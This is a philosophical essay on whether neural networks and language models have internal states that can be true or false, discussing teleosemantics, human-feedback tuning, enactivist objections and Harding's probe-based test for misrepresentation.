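Williams, following Shea, thinks that training history determines a network's task. Pretraining rewards likely continuations whether or not they are true. In tuning with human feedback, developers train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict which answers people prefer. The reward model then scores the language model's answers. If the raters prefer honest answers, the meaning of an answer helps determine whether the language model becomes more likely to give it. Williams concludes that models tuned this way can have the task of answering truthfully.

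*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the opposite view, that all of training consists of predicting tokens. This fits the part of tuning in which the model learns to continue sample conversations. It fits the use of a reward model less well, because the language model then writes its own answer and receives a score for it, and there is no correct next token to predict.

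The table's verdicts on outputs don't automatically apply to the states behind them. A pretrained model might represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. Williams imagines a prompt that calls for the style of someone who knows little geography. The model could start from the correct relation between a country and its capital and then shift its answer away from the truth. If it named Sydney as the capital of Australia, the output would succeed as a prediction, and the internal state would correctly represent Canberra. After the move to Kraków, a model that worked this way would have a false state about Poland, even though "Warsaw" remained the best prediction.

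Alternatively, the model may rely only on which words occur together. Williams proposes to test between the two possibilities by changing how a model's activations are arranged. One change would make the arrangement more like the real relations between countries and capitals. Another would make it more like the statistics of words, in which "Nigeria" may appear more often with "Lagos" than with the capital, Abuja. Whichever change improves performance more would show which relation the model uses.

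But even this test requires a decision about the task. Chen and colleagues (2023) had already shifted the activations of two language models along directions that seemed to encode latitude and longitude. Shifting them away from a city's real location made the models worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that neither model had been tuned with human feedback, so the relevant measure of success was how probable the answers were as text, not whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also did not compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations matched word statistics.

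### Facts or human beliefs?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that tuning can connect a model's states to the world. They require that a state carry information about something and that a selection process favoured it for doing so. Text meets the informational requirement indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote it. In a later Brains Blog post, they call the appeal to tuning their most straightforward argument for the selection requirement. When developers tune a model for factual accuracy, an answer's success depends on how things are. States that help produce true answers persist because of the information they carry. They do not claim that such a model understands language or has a mind.

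The ICML 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* also starts from teleosemantics but gives a rival account. It concludes that the states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in texts and in people's annotations of model outputs. On this account, "Warsaw" would be correct until people learned of the move, and the model could be wrong only about what people think.

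An invented example shows why the two accounts give different results. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 factual answers, and that their beliefs are true in 950 cases and false in 50. A model that always states the truth will win approval 950 times. A model that always states what the raters believe will win it all 1,000 times, including the 50 times when they are wrong. The frog's history is different, because snapping at a pellet never fed a frog, however much the pellet looked like a fly. For a language model tuned only on ratings, approval plays the role that food plays for the frog, and a false answer can win approval.

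Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that the raters approved most answers because they were true, and that the 50 mistakes are faults in the training, like a teacher occasionally miscorrecting a child. This would be a good reply if raters checked every answer against reliable evidence. If they rely on what they already believe, the facts affect training only through their beliefs, and it's more natural to say that the training selected for agreement with those beliefs. Feedback that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion would strengthen the case for states about the world. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robots whose training combines images and language with bodily positions and movements. They argue that at least some of the robots' internal states persist because they help the robots choose actions that have the right results.

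Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, objects to the whole comparison with animals, arguing that teleosemantics became credible as an account of creatures without language, which evolution selected for success at things like feeding and fleeing. Training selects language models for producing adequate language, and their connection to the world comes from the people who rate them. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer this sort of worry by pointing out that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and instruments, although they accept that a model's complete dependence on such links is a substantial difference. The example of ancient cities shows that a state can be about something its owner has never encountered, but it doesn't settle whether training on ratings selects for accuracy about those cities or for agreement with what people believe about them.

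### When predicting text favours tracking the world

Even without tuning, predicting text well might require a network to distinguish between different states of the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that this happens in restricted domains such as board games, where the position on the board determines which moves can come next. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when distinguishing two possibilities is useful.

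Let *W* be the state of the world, *C* the text so far and *Y* the next token. The network encodes the state of the world as *X*, which may give the same code to several states. The lowest loss that it can then achieve is

L* = H(Y | C, W) + I(Y; W | C, X).

The term H(Y | C, W) is the uncertainty about the next token that would remain even given the exact state of the world. When the network merges several states of the world, the other term measures how much more one could learn about the next token by knowing which of them was the real one. This second term is zero exactly when the network merges only states that lead to the same predictions in practically every context that occurs in training.

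Suppose a network gives the same code to two states of the world that are equally likely beforehand, one in which Poland's capital is Warsaw and one in which it is Kraków. If people write the same things in both states, even the best possible predictor need not distinguish them. But suppose that in 1 context in 100, the next word is "Warsaw" 90 per cent of the time and "Kraków" 10 per cent of the time in the first state, and the reverse in the second. A network that merges the states can do no better than 50–50 in those contexts. Its average loss there is 1 bit instead of 0.469, a difference of 0.531 bits, or about 0.005 bits per token over all contexts. Dalla Riva predicts that a pressure towards simpler networks will first remove distinctions that improve prediction this little.

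The condition concerns the best solution to the training problem, and Dalla Riva does not claim that gradient descent finds that solution in realistic models. He checked the mathematics using a very small language model and texts such as *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* in several languages, treating the language of the text as the state of the world. He also describes how tuning, or competition between successive models, can restore distinctions that predicting text only weakly supports.

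The result gives some support to both sides. Training on text can favour a network that tracks the world, provided that differences in the world change what people write. But if Poland's capital stayed in Warsaw while every newspaper reported that it had moved, the texts could be exactly the same as if it had. Training on them would not favour a network that distinguishes the two situations. Distinguishing two situations is also not the same as having a state that is true or false of one of them.

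### The purposes of designers and users

The conference abstract *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes to determine a system's function from the purposes of the people who design, deploy or use it, ignoring its training history ("etiology"). If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, that is its function, even if it was trained only to predict text. A component gets its function from what it contributes to the system's purpose. On this view, answering "Warsaw" after the capital moves is a failure, whatever the raters believed.

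Hurshman objected in 2024 that the parts of an opaque network cannot get functions from engineers' intentions, because the engineers have no beliefs about what those parts do. The abstract's counterexample is Roman concrete, in which certain minerals form tiny plates that make it resistant to seawater. Roman builders did not know this, but they wanted concrete that would last in the sea, so forming the plates is a function of the minerals.

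This proposal suits the way engineers work. Researchers who look for representations inside a model usually want to predict its failures at the tasks people use it for now, and they may not care what an earlier stage of training rewarded. But the proposal also makes content depend on how people use the model. If one company used a model to answer geography questions and another used an exact copy to write dialogue for badly informed characters, the same activations could have different contents, and a change in a customer's plans could turn a correct state into an incorrect one. This is acceptable for a fuel gauge, whose meaning depends on us anyway, but it will not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a network's states have content independently of the people who use it.

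The abstract's explanation of misrepresentation also needs Harding's further condition, that the rest of the system treats a component's state as indicating something that isn't so. The abstract requires only that the component has the function of carrying information about something and fails to do so, and by that definition even an unplugged fuel gauge would count as misrepresenting.

### A duplicate without a history

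Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment challenges every theory that derives content from the past. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, the molecules form an exact duplicate of a living person. Swampman walks and talks like the original, but neither evolution nor learning shaped his brain. A theory based on history therefore seems to imply that his thoughts are not about anything, and that he can't be mistaken about where he lives.

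As Landau and Keren report, Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but he thinks they can acquire it once Swampman begins to interact with his surroundings and learn from the results. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that Swampman's thoughts may be meaningless when they first appear, but that his brain soon starts to improve their match with the world as he looks around. This reply isn't available to theories that rely on evolution alone.

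For a network, the equivalent accident would be a random choice of starting weights that happened to match those of a trained chatbot. The chance of this is negligible, but it is a useful test case. An ordinary copy of a trained model is no problem for a theory based on training, because its weights come from the original's training. The accidental chatbot was never trained, and if nobody trains it later, Shea's reply does not help, because its weights never change in response to success or failure. It would answer "Warsaw" or "Kraków" exactly as the trained model does, and an engineer could predict its errors in the same way. Yet the theory would count some of the trained model's states as false and deny that the accidental model's states were about anything.

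Defenders of teleosemantics can accept this result. A lump of tissue that formed by accident and pumps blood may not have pumping as its function either, even if it helps the person it is in. They aim to explain the content of states that actually exist, all of which have histories. Still, the case shows that history adds nothing to the explanation of how a network produces a particular output. If content is supposed to help explain this, it seems a mistake to base content on history. Deployment functions, by contrast, would give the accidental chatbot's states a standard of correctness as soon as someone used it to answer questions.

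### Judging a state by its predictions

Another way to do without history is to judge a state by the predictions it leads to. Someone looks out at night, forms the horse state and expects a torch to show a horse. The torch shows a cow, so the state was wrong. If the person had expected brown hair or black-and-white patches with equal confidence, "horse or cow at night" would have been a fair description of the state, and there would have been no mistake. This standard applies to Swampman as soon as he expects anything. It also covers things that never mattered to anyone's survival, such as the difference between a star and a comet.

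The proposal is attractive because what the system does next provides evidence for the narrower content. Selection may not provide such evidence, since perhaps none of the person's ancestors ever saw a cow at night. But a failed prediction does not by itself show which state was at fault. A person who correctly recognises a horse may expect it to eat a carrot, and be wrong because the horse is ill. Many mistakes also go undiscovered, so the standard would have to include predictions that the state *would* lead to if someone switched on a torch.

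A deeper problem is that a prediction can be wrong only if it is about something. If we explain the content of the horse state by the expectation of seeing a horse, we still have to explain why that expectation is about a horse and not about anything that looks like a horse in torchlight.

Language models do not clearly escape this problem. Their outputs are explicit probabilities for the next token, which we can compare with the text that follows, but treating those probabilities as predictions relies on how developers trained the model or on how people use it. If a model gives "Warsaw" a probability of 0.9 and the text continues with "Warsaw", its loss on that token is −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. If it gave "Kraków" 0.05 and the text continues with "Kraków", the loss is about 4.3 bits. One such surprise does not make the model wrong, just as rain does not make a forecast of a 5 per cent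 chance of rain wrong, so the comparison has to cover many cases. A text-only model also predicts only text in this way. If Poland's government moved to Kraków, the model's predictions would be as good as before for as long as people went on writing "Warsaw", whereas a traveller who still believed that Warsaw was the capital would arrive there and find that the government had left.

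## Malfunction without truth conditions

Suppose a small network sorts farm photographs into horses and cows. Its last layer receives two activations, *a* and *b*. In the training photographs, *a* was usually high when the animal had a horse's outline, and *b* was usually high when its coat had patches. The layer computes two scores and outputs the label with the higher one:

horse = 3a − 2b

cow = −a + 4b

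A daytime photograph of a patched cow gives a = 0.2 and b = 0.9. The horse score is −1.2 and the cow score is 3.4, so the network outputs "cow". At night, the same cow's outline is unclear and its patches hardly show, giving a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. The horse score is now 1.3 and the cow score is −0.1, so the network outputs "horse".

The dark photograph produced a low *b*, which lowered the cow score. This arithmetic explains the label without reference to anything false. A defender of content could still say that *b* was false, because it indicated a plain coat and the cow has patches. Anti-representationalists object to that claim, though they accept that the network failed to do what it was supposed to do, as a pump does when it stops pumping.

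### Targets without descriptions

Hutto and Myin (2013), in *Radicalizing enactivism*, defend the best-known version of this view. They apply it to *basic* minds, by which they mean cognition that doesn't depend on public language. Their argument agrees with teleosemantics about much of what happens when a frog snaps at a pellet:

1. Selection can direct a creature's states at something. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors when it caught flies, so flies are its target.
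2. Having a target makes failure possible. A frog that snaps at a pellet has missed its target.
3. Missing a target is different from being false. A state with content presents the world as being a certain way, and it is true or accurate only if the world is that way. A state can have the job of guiding the frog's tongue towards flies without presenting anything as a fly.
4. The frog's nervous system, surroundings and evolutionary history explain its behaviour completely, so content would add nothing to the explanation.
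5. There is therefore no good reason to think that the frog's states have content.

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, call this directedness without content "Ur-intentionality". They call the theory behind it "teleosemiotics", because it keeps teleosemantics' appeal to functions but drops its semantics. Steiner (2019), in *Untangling the Knot of Intentionality*, similarly distinguishes a state's being directed at an object from its having content.

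Applying the argument to the farm network assumes that training can give an activation a target, as evolution can. If so, training favoured *b* for responding to patched coats, and *b* missed its target when it failed to respond to one at night, but it wasn't false.

The third step is the most controversial. Hutto and Myin support it with what they call the Hard Problem of Content, the problem of explaining, using only what natural science already accepts, how any state could be true or false. Correlations and structural similarities are everywhere in nature, but they set no standard that a state could fail to meet. Functions do set a standard, but Hutto and Myin think that failing to meet it is not the same as being false. A heart in cardiac arrest fails to pump blood, but nobody would call it false. We therefore need some reason to think that a malfunction in the frog's visual system is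 a falsehood.

Hutto and Myin also argue that content requires more specificity than selection can supply. We can describe the frog's target as a fly, as food or as a small, dark, moving thing, and all three descriptions may be right. This is no problem if the fly is only a target. In his *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, Mohan Matthen gives the example of wrestling with the tallest man in Regina, Saskatchewan, which you can do without knowing how tall he is. But a thought presents its object in a particular way. Someone can believe that the man in front of them is strong without believing that the tallest man in Regina is strong. Hutto and Myin think that biology can't determine which description the frog's state would present the fly under.

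Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this argument combines two requirements that we should keep separate. They accept that a state must be able to be true or false, but reject the requirement that it present its object under a particular description. The fuel gauge suggests that they are right to separate the two. Its reading is wrong when the tank is empty, whether we describe the missing liquid as petrol or as what the driver bought on Tuesday.

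Mann and Pain defend Millikan's theory, on which a signal's truth condition depends on what its consumer needs to do its job. The frog's tongue control is such a consumer, because evolution shaped it together with the visual cells whose signals it uses. The heart contains no such consumer. Their account also separates falsity from malfunction. If a frog's cells misfire just as a fly passes, the malfunction produces a signal that is true by accident. Mann and Pain complain that critics who want more from a truth condition rarely explain what is missing.

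Mann and Pain discuss an example from the philosopher John Haugeland. A species of insect-eating bird has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, because most of the poisonous butterflies in its habitat are yellow. Because of a limitation in how its visual system detects yellow, it also avoids harmless butterflies with an unusual pattern of red and green stripes. Haugeland thinks that biology doesn't justify saying that the birds mistake the stripes for yellow, because every normal bird responds to the stripes in the same way. In his view, only an individual bird can fall short of the norm for its species, so the most that we could say is that the species' powers of discrimination have a design limitation.

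The example suits artificial networks, because every copy of the farm network will give the night photograph the same label, so no copy does worse than the others. But unlike the birds, the network was trained on photographs labelled by people who could tell horses from cows without it, for instance by visiting the field. If the labellers' judgements help to determine what the network is supposed to do, every copy can be wrong in the same way.

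Giving up truth conditions also leaves some of the problems of teleosemantics unsolved. Raleigh, in *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, points out that Hutto and Myin still use biological function to exclude pellets from the frog's target. They must therefore explain why the target is flies and not, say, edible flying insects, a different set because some flies may be poisonous. Swampman is also a problem for them, since a creature without a history would have no targets. In the farm network, anyone who says *b* missed its target is assuming that the target was patched coats in general, not just patched coats in daylight.

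### Truth in language

Hutto and Myin accept that people have thoughts with content. They think this content arises when people learn to use public symbols and hold one another to standards. For example, someone who points at an animal and says "That's a horse" has made a claim that others can check and correct. To make room for such an explanation, *The natural origins of content* (Hutto and Satne, 2015) recommends giving up the assumption that directedness always involves content. If it did, a creature would already need states with content to learn the practices that are supposed to produce content.

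Miłkowski (2015), in *The Hard Problem of Content*, accuses Hutto and Myin of a double standard. The logician Alfred Tarski defined truth precisely for formal languages, but he stressed that his definition did not work for languages like English. We can still say when a simple English sentence is true. Similarly, we lack a full theory of accuracy for simple mental states but can often say what would make one accurate. If the lack of a complete theory doesn't count against truth in language, Miłkowski argues, it should not count against truth in basic minds. To be consistent, Hutto and Myin would otherwise have to deny that anything is true or false, which nobody could put forward as true.

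Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is insoluble only for theories limited to correlation, structure and biological function. An explanation that starts from language can also use anthropology, developmental psychology and other sciences of social life. This answers the charge of inconsistency if social practices supply a norm of truth that biological functions do not. But Raleigh, who has some sympathy for this approach, finds that Hutto and Myin give few details of how it would work.

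Even if all content comes from language, parts of a machine might still have content derived from it. Raleigh uses Daniel Dennett's example of a pocket calculator. Its numerals may have meaning only because people do arithmetic, but an engineer trying to understand the device will still find it useful to identify the part that carries the one. In the farm network, "horse" and "cow" are also public words, which people applied to the training photographs. Hutto and Myin's own explanation of content therefore allows *b* to have derived content, though it doesn't establish that it does.

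### Accuracy and usefulness

Tyler Burge also denies that a failure of function is an inaccuracy, but he defends mental representation. According to the *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity, by Tyler Burge* (2012), he holds that representations by their nature have conditions for being correct. He thinks we can't reduce them to reliable causation, information or function, and that we can't do without them because psychology routinely uses them in its explanations. He thinks they first appear in perception.

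His argument against functions is that biological success is practical. A trait has its function because it helped creatures survive and reproduce, whereas a state is accurate if it fits the world, and one often occurs without the other. Suppose that an animal uses 1 unit of energy when it flees and would lose 100 if caught, and that 1 rustle in 50 comes from a predator. If the animal flees from all 50 rustles, it loses 50 units, whereas if it ignores them, it loses 100, so fleeing every time is the better policy. Yet if the animal's alarm state means "predator", the state is inaccurate 49 times out of 50. The animal could also see a predator accurately and get caught anyway.

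Training can create the same mismatch. If the farm network's developers penalise calling a horse a cow ten times as heavily as calling a cow a horse, the network with the lowest loss may label many cows as horses. A low loss then doesn't guarantee accurate labels, let alone accurate states in the middle of the network.

Defenders of functions reply to the example of the rustles that the animal has the alarm because of the rare predators. On the other 49 occasions, the alarm therefore doesn't bring the benefit it exists to bring, although the animal isn't foolish to flee. This reply makes inaccuracy coincide with the absence of a particular benefit, not with harm. Vicente, in *Burge on representation and biological function*, considers three of Burge's arguments against explaining representation by biological function and finds none convincing.

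Burge could still say that the reply assumes what it should explain. Even if we find a practical condition that holds whenever the state is accurate, this alone doesn't show that accuracy consists in meeting that condition. Burge instead asks whether the best scientific explanation of an ability refers to states that can be accurate. In perceptual psychology he emphasises *constancies*, such as the ability to see an object as the same size whether it is near or far. Simple organisms that merely respond to stimulation, like the magnetic bacteria, register information without representing anything.

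Burge's criterion might allow a neural network to have accurate or inaccurate states, but missing a target would not be enough to make a state inaccurate. A researcher would need to show, for example, that *b* responds to patches across changes in distance, angle and light, and that this constancy explains what the network can do. The night photograph might then be a case where a real constancy broke down. If *b* responded only to bright spots in the picture, Burge would have little reason to describe it as inaccurate about a cow.

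### Does content explain anything?

The fourth step of Hutto and Myin's argument is that content adds nothing to explanations of basic cognition. In a comment on one of their posts, the neuroscientist Eric Thomson offered birdsong as a counterexample. A young bird listens to an adult's song and may then stay silent for months. It sings badly at first, but it compares its own song with the one it remembers and gradually corrects the differences. If the bird goes deaf before it starts to sing, it never learns the song. Thomson thinks we can't explain this learning without a stored representation of the adult's song, because the bird needs something to compare its own song with.

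Myin replied that the adult's song changes the structure of the young bird's brain, and that these changes affect how the bird later learns to sing. The changes are specific to that song, but he saw no need to say that the brain stored information about it. Thomson answered that a systematic correlation between the brain and the song is itself information, and that information with the function of guiding behaviour is enough for content.

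A comparison by itself does not show that anything has truth conditions. Training the farm network also involves an error signal, but this number only measures how far the output is from the label, and a large value does not make it false. The stronger reason for content in Thomson's example is the long delay. If something alters the stored pattern during the silent months, the bird will correct its song until it fits the altered pattern, and then sing the wrong song with no error signal remaining. It seems natural to explain this by saying that the bird misremembers the song. Myin could say instead that its brain no longer corresponds to the song in the way that such learning normally requires.

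Shea's general argument for content, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), is that correct representation explains a system's successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. A causal account that traced each episode from the input through every internal step would omit the relation to distant things that the successful episodes share. Suppose the farm network sees 1,000 photographs of patched cows. In 950 of them *b* is high, and the network labels 940 of those correctly. In the other 50 *b* is low, and it labels only 5 correctly. The pixels differ in every photograph, but we can usually predict whether the network will succeed if we know whether *b* represents the coat correctly.

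Hutto and Myin can accept almost all of this. Mann and Pain point out that Hutto and Myin already agree that correspondences between internal states and the world explain successful behaviour, and that they appeal to functions to say which correspondences matter. Hutto and Myin would say that the network does well when *b* corresponds to the cow's coat and badly when it does not. Mann and Pain therefore worry that the two sides might differ only in wording, though they think Hutto and Myin really disagree with Millikan about the demand for a particular description. Raleigh has a similar worry about Hutto and Myin's claim that the brain exploits map-like properties without consulting a map.

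Hutto and Myin deny that the dispute is merely verbal. Some theorists hold that the brain processes information in a *medium-independent* way, meaning that the processing depends on differences between states and not on what the states are made of. If talk of information processing has misled these theorists, the brain may not compute at all, which would be an important discovery. This answer is reasonable for brains but doesn't help with artificial networks. The farm network is clearly medium-independent, since it can run on different kinds of chip, and we can still disagree about whether *b* was false.

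However, "failed to track patches" covers more cases than "misrepresented the coat". Suppose that the connection carrying *b* breaks, so that *b* takes random values. It now fails to track patches in every photograph, but on Harding's account it represents nothing about them, because it carries no information. In the night photograph, *b* took the value that plain coats usually produce, and the last layer used it as it does for plain coats. An anti-representationalist can describe this difference too, but the state they describe meets Harding's conditions for misrepresentation, and refusing to call it false then makes little difference to the explanation.

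The choice matters more in larger systems. Matthen gives the example of Sally, who believes that *p* and that if *p* then *q*. We expect her to conclude that *q*, but correlation alone gives us no reason to expect this, because each belief could correlate perfectly with the facts without the two ever combining. Matthen concludes that content belongs to states in a system that treats them according to the logic of the information they carry. He also mentions a dog that has learned to expect food at five o'clock. If none comes, it sits by its bowl, whines, slobbers and pesters its owner, so one learned association controls many kinds of behaviour.

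The farm network uses *b* for only one decision, so we lose little by describing *b* in causal terms. A network that also described animals' coats and estimated their milk yields might use the same state for all three tasks. If the state indicated a plain coat at night, we would expect it to cause several errors consistent with one another. An anti-representationalist could explain these by their common cause. But the simplest way to predict which answers will go wrong, and how, would be to ask what would follow if the coat were plain. Assuming that the state has content is therefore useful for prediction, though this may not convince someone who thinks that usefulness doesn't make the assumption literally true.

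### Egan's gloss

Egan holds roughly that position. On her account, the scientific theory of a mechanism specifies a mathematical function that the mechanism computes. Her standard example is David Marr's theory of early vision, in which part of the visual system takes in light intensities and computes where they change most sharply. It would compute the same function in surroundings where those changes had nothing to do with the edges of objects. In our surroundings the changes often occur at edges, which is why the computation helps us to see. Theorists describe the mechanism as representing edges because this connects the mathematics with the ability they want to explain. Egan calls this description a gloss and does not count it as part of the theory itself.

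The last layer of the farm network computed 3a − 2b and −a + 4b correctly for the night photograph, so it made no mistake according to the mathematical theory. A researcher who wants to know why the network does worse at night can say that *b* misrepresented the cow's coat. Another researcher, who wants to use the same activation to measure contrast, could say that *b* was accurate. Egan's account allows both descriptions, because what we say a state represents depends partly on the purpose of the explanation.

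Hutto and Myin think that ascribing content to basic cognition is a mistake, whereas Egan thinks it is legitimate and often helpful. A gloss can make Shea's pattern of successes and failures clear. Shea treats the content as a real property of the system because it explains this pattern. For Egan, the usefulness of the explanation is enough, and we need not add that the mechanism has content independently of our interests. If she is right, the mislabelled cow can't be independent evidence that the network has content, because it counts as a misrepresentation only under a gloss that already ascribes content to *b*.

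### Misleading appearances

Another way to avoid false inner states is to locate the mistake in judgment instead of perception. Roberts, in a review of *Radicalizing Enactivism*, objects that Hutto and Myin have trouble distinguishing accurate experiences from illusions, since they deny that perception presents things as being any particular way. Charles Travis, whose *The Silence of the Senses* (2004) influenced them, shares that denial but explains illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one ends in outward-pointing arrowheads and the other in inward-pointing ones. For Travis, perception only makes the lines available to us. They do look the way unequal lines often look, which is misleading, but the mistake occurs when someone judges from this look that they are unequal.

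A cow at night may look just like a horse at night. If we apply Travis's account to the farm network, the camera supplied a misleading picture and *a* and *b* took the values such a picture produces, but none of this was false. If outputting "horse" is a judgement, the network made a mistake only at this last step. Otherwise, the only mistaken judgement belongs to the farmer who reads the label and believes it.

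This description is attractive for the photograph but harder to apply to the activations. Mann and Pain note that Travis's analysis is about conscious awareness, which the senders and receivers of signals generally lack. The cow can look like a horse to the farmer, but we have no reason to think that *b* looks like anything to the last layer. The description also needs someone to be misled. Travis does not try to explain judgement without content, so his account does not reduce every mistake in a thinking system to a failure of function. If the network makes judgements, it has states that can be false, though these would come later than *a* and *b*.

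### Did the network malfunction?

The farm network multiplied and added exactly as its program required, so in one ordinary sense it did not malfunction. The word "malfunction" may therefore not be a safe choice, even though it seems to avoid any commitment to content.

Suppose instead that a hardware fault in memory changes the sign of the weight 4, so that the cow score becomes −a − 4b. For the daytime photograph this score is −3.8, which is lower than the horse score of −1.2, and the network wrongly outputs "horse". Now suppose that the fault changes the sign of the weight 3 instead. For the night photograph the horse score becomes −1.7, the cow score is still −0.1, and the network outputs "cow". This label is correct, although the network gets the same photograph wrong when it is working perfectly. Whether a machine is malfunctioning therefore doesn't determine whether its answer is right.

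Philosophers of computing call a failure to compute the right result *miscomputation*. In *Physical Computation* (2015), Gualtiero Piccinini defines a physical computer as a mechanism with the function of transforming its states according to a rule, and he doesn't require those states to represent anything. If the rule gives output *o* for input *i*, the mechanism miscomputes when it receives *i* and produces something else. This gives the anti-representationalist a notion of error without content, but whether the network's output for the night photograph is an error depends on which rule we choose. The network made an error if the rule is to output "cow" for every photograph of a cow, but the weights don't contain that rule, and the network computed correctly by the rule they do define.

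Piccinini bases a computer's functions on what it contributes to the goals of organisms, including the people who make and use it. Joe Dewhurst, in *Computing Mechanisms Without Proper Functions* (2018), prefers to do without such functions. He thinks a mechanism computes only relative to an explanatory perspective, though its physical structure limits which perspectives are suitable. His view requires fewer assumptions about purposes and history, but it implies that whether the farm network miscomputed also depends on the perspective. In that respect, miscomputation resembles Egan's gloss.

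Luciano Floridi, Nir Fresco and Giuseppe Primiero ask, in *On Malfunctioning Software* (2015), whether software can malfunction as a worn-out brake can. They distinguish *dysfunction*, in which an artefact doesn't do what it is supposed to do, from *misfunction*, in which it may do this but also has unwanted effects. They argue that a piece of software, considered as a type rather than as a copy on a particular machine, can't dysfunction, because its design already determines what it will do, whereas a brake may fail to live up to its design. They think software types can misfunction, but only in a limited sense.

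Trained weights are like software in this respect, since every working copy gives the night photograph the same label. But programmers usually start with a specification, such as a rule for calculating tax, and then write instructions that are supposed to meet it. Nobody decided that the farm network's weights should be 3, −2, −1 and 4. Training produced them from examples, and there may be no written specification against which to check them. If we want to call the wrong label a malfunction, we must say what kind of failure it was:

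| Kind of failure | Example in the farm network | Standard that it departs from |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A memory error turns 3 into −3 | The stored program and the chip's specification |
| Faulty implementation | A programmer attaches the word "horse" to the cow score | The algorithm that the developers intended |
| Poor design | The developers want a network that works at night, but train it only on daytime photographs | The purpose for which they built it |
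| Use outside the intended conditions | A farmer connects a daytime network to a night camera | The conditions that the developers had in mind |

We can identify the hardware fault without knowing what the network is for. Engineers can run the same calculation on another chip and compare the numbers, without checking which animal was in the photograph. For the other three, we also need to know what someone intended, or find another source for the standard. The night photograph could be a case of poor design or unsuitable use, though the calculation is the same either way. It is poor design if the developers promised that the network would work at night, and unsuitable use by the farmer if they warned against it. If nobody considered night use, there may be no fact about which it is.

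Training history could supply the missing standard, but if the training photographs were all taken by day, it would not settle whether the network is supposed to recognise cows in general or only cows in daylight. Someone who says that the network merely malfunctioned has to settle this too, just like someone who says that it misrepresented the cow. They only avoid the further step of deriving a state's truth conditions from what it is supposed to respond to.

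That step is hard to avoid for the output. A classifier's job is to give each picture the right label, and "cow" is right only if the picture shows a cow, so a description of the failure already mentions the truth of a word. Hutto and Myin can accept this, since they think that public language has truth conditions. The anti-representationalist description is still available for *b*, since nobody used *b* as a word for anything.

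## How to test whether an internal state misrepresents

The farm network was small enough for us to see which number led to the wrong label. In a network with billions of weights, a researcher who blames a mistake on an internal state needs evidence that the state caused it and was wrong in a particular way. Harding has proposed a test meant to provide this evidence. Another approach compares the network with a simple algorithm and treats departures from the algorithm as errors.

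### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding imagines that BERT, a 2018 language model further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room". In her example, a researcher suggests that the model processed "waltzes" as a verb, as in "she waltzes", when here it is a noun. If so, some state inside the model misrepresents the word's part of speech.

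Harding gives three criteria for a pattern of activations to represent a property such as part of speech. She regards them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete theory:

1. *Information*: the activations carry information about the property.
2. *Use*: the system uses this information to perform its task.
3. *Misrepresentation*: the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

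Researchers can use a probe to test whether activations carry information about a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty about the property that remains once we know the activations. If nouns and verbs are equally common, the uncertainty starts at 1 bit, so an average loss of 0.2 bits on new sentences shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property.

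To test whether the model uses information about a property, the researcher changes the activations so that the probes become less certain about that property, then checks whether the output gets worse in the way that losing the information would predict. Suppose a model has to continue "The man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If making the probes less certain about grammatical number makes the two words equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, it still matches the verb to the subject, and the intervention has affected something else.

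Yetman omits the criterion of misrepresentation, but Harding considers it important because people who study language models usually want to explain the models' failures. Her test for misrepresentation reverses the test for use. The researcher takes a case that the model gets wrong, corrects the suspected state and checks whether the output improves.

### Correcting a state

To correct a state, we need a measure of how far a probe's reading is from the truth. Harding uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which compares two sets of probabilities *p* and *q* for the same labels *z*:

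D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(z) · ln [p(z) / q(z)].

This is the average extra surprise for someone who expects the labels with probabilities *q* when their real probabilities are *p*. It is zero if *p* and *q* are identical. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

In Harding's sentence, "waltzes" is definitely a noun, so the true distribution gives "noun" a probability of 1 and every other label 0. Only one term of the sum remains, and the divergence is −ln q(noun). In an invented example, a probe gives "noun" a probability of 0.2 before the intervention and 0.9 after it, so the divergence falls from −ln 0.2 = 1.609 nats to −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats.

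Let *h* be the model's activations for the sentence, *a* the intervention, so that *a(h)* is the changed activations, and *g* a probe for part of speech. Harding defines the following terms:

- The intervention meets the *modify* condition for a chosen target *q* if it moves the probe's reading towards *q*: D(q ‖ g(a(h))) < D(q ‖ g(h)).
- It meets the *control* condition for another property *Y* if it leaves the reading of a probe for *Y* almost unchanged: D(g_Y(h) ‖ g_Y(a(h))) ≈ 0.
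- It is a *correct* intervention if it meets the modify condition with the true label as its target, and the control condition for all other properties.

The activations misrepresent the word's part of speech if a correct intervention improves the output in the expected way.

The control condition is meant to rule out other explanations of the improvement. Suppose that a probe for grammatical number gives "plural" a probability of 0.95 before the intervention. If the probability is 0.94 afterwards, the divergence is only 0.001 nats. If it is 0.5, the divergence is 0.49 nats, and the altered information about number may have changed the model's judgement.

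One way to make such an intervention is to adjust the activations in many small steps. Each step brings the reading for part of speech closer to "noun", with a penalty for moving the readings of the other probes. It would be easier to copy in the activations from a sentence that the model gets right, but Harding objects that this instead shows what would happen if the state were as it is in the other sentence. This corrects the state only if it was correct in that sentence and the other properties were the same.

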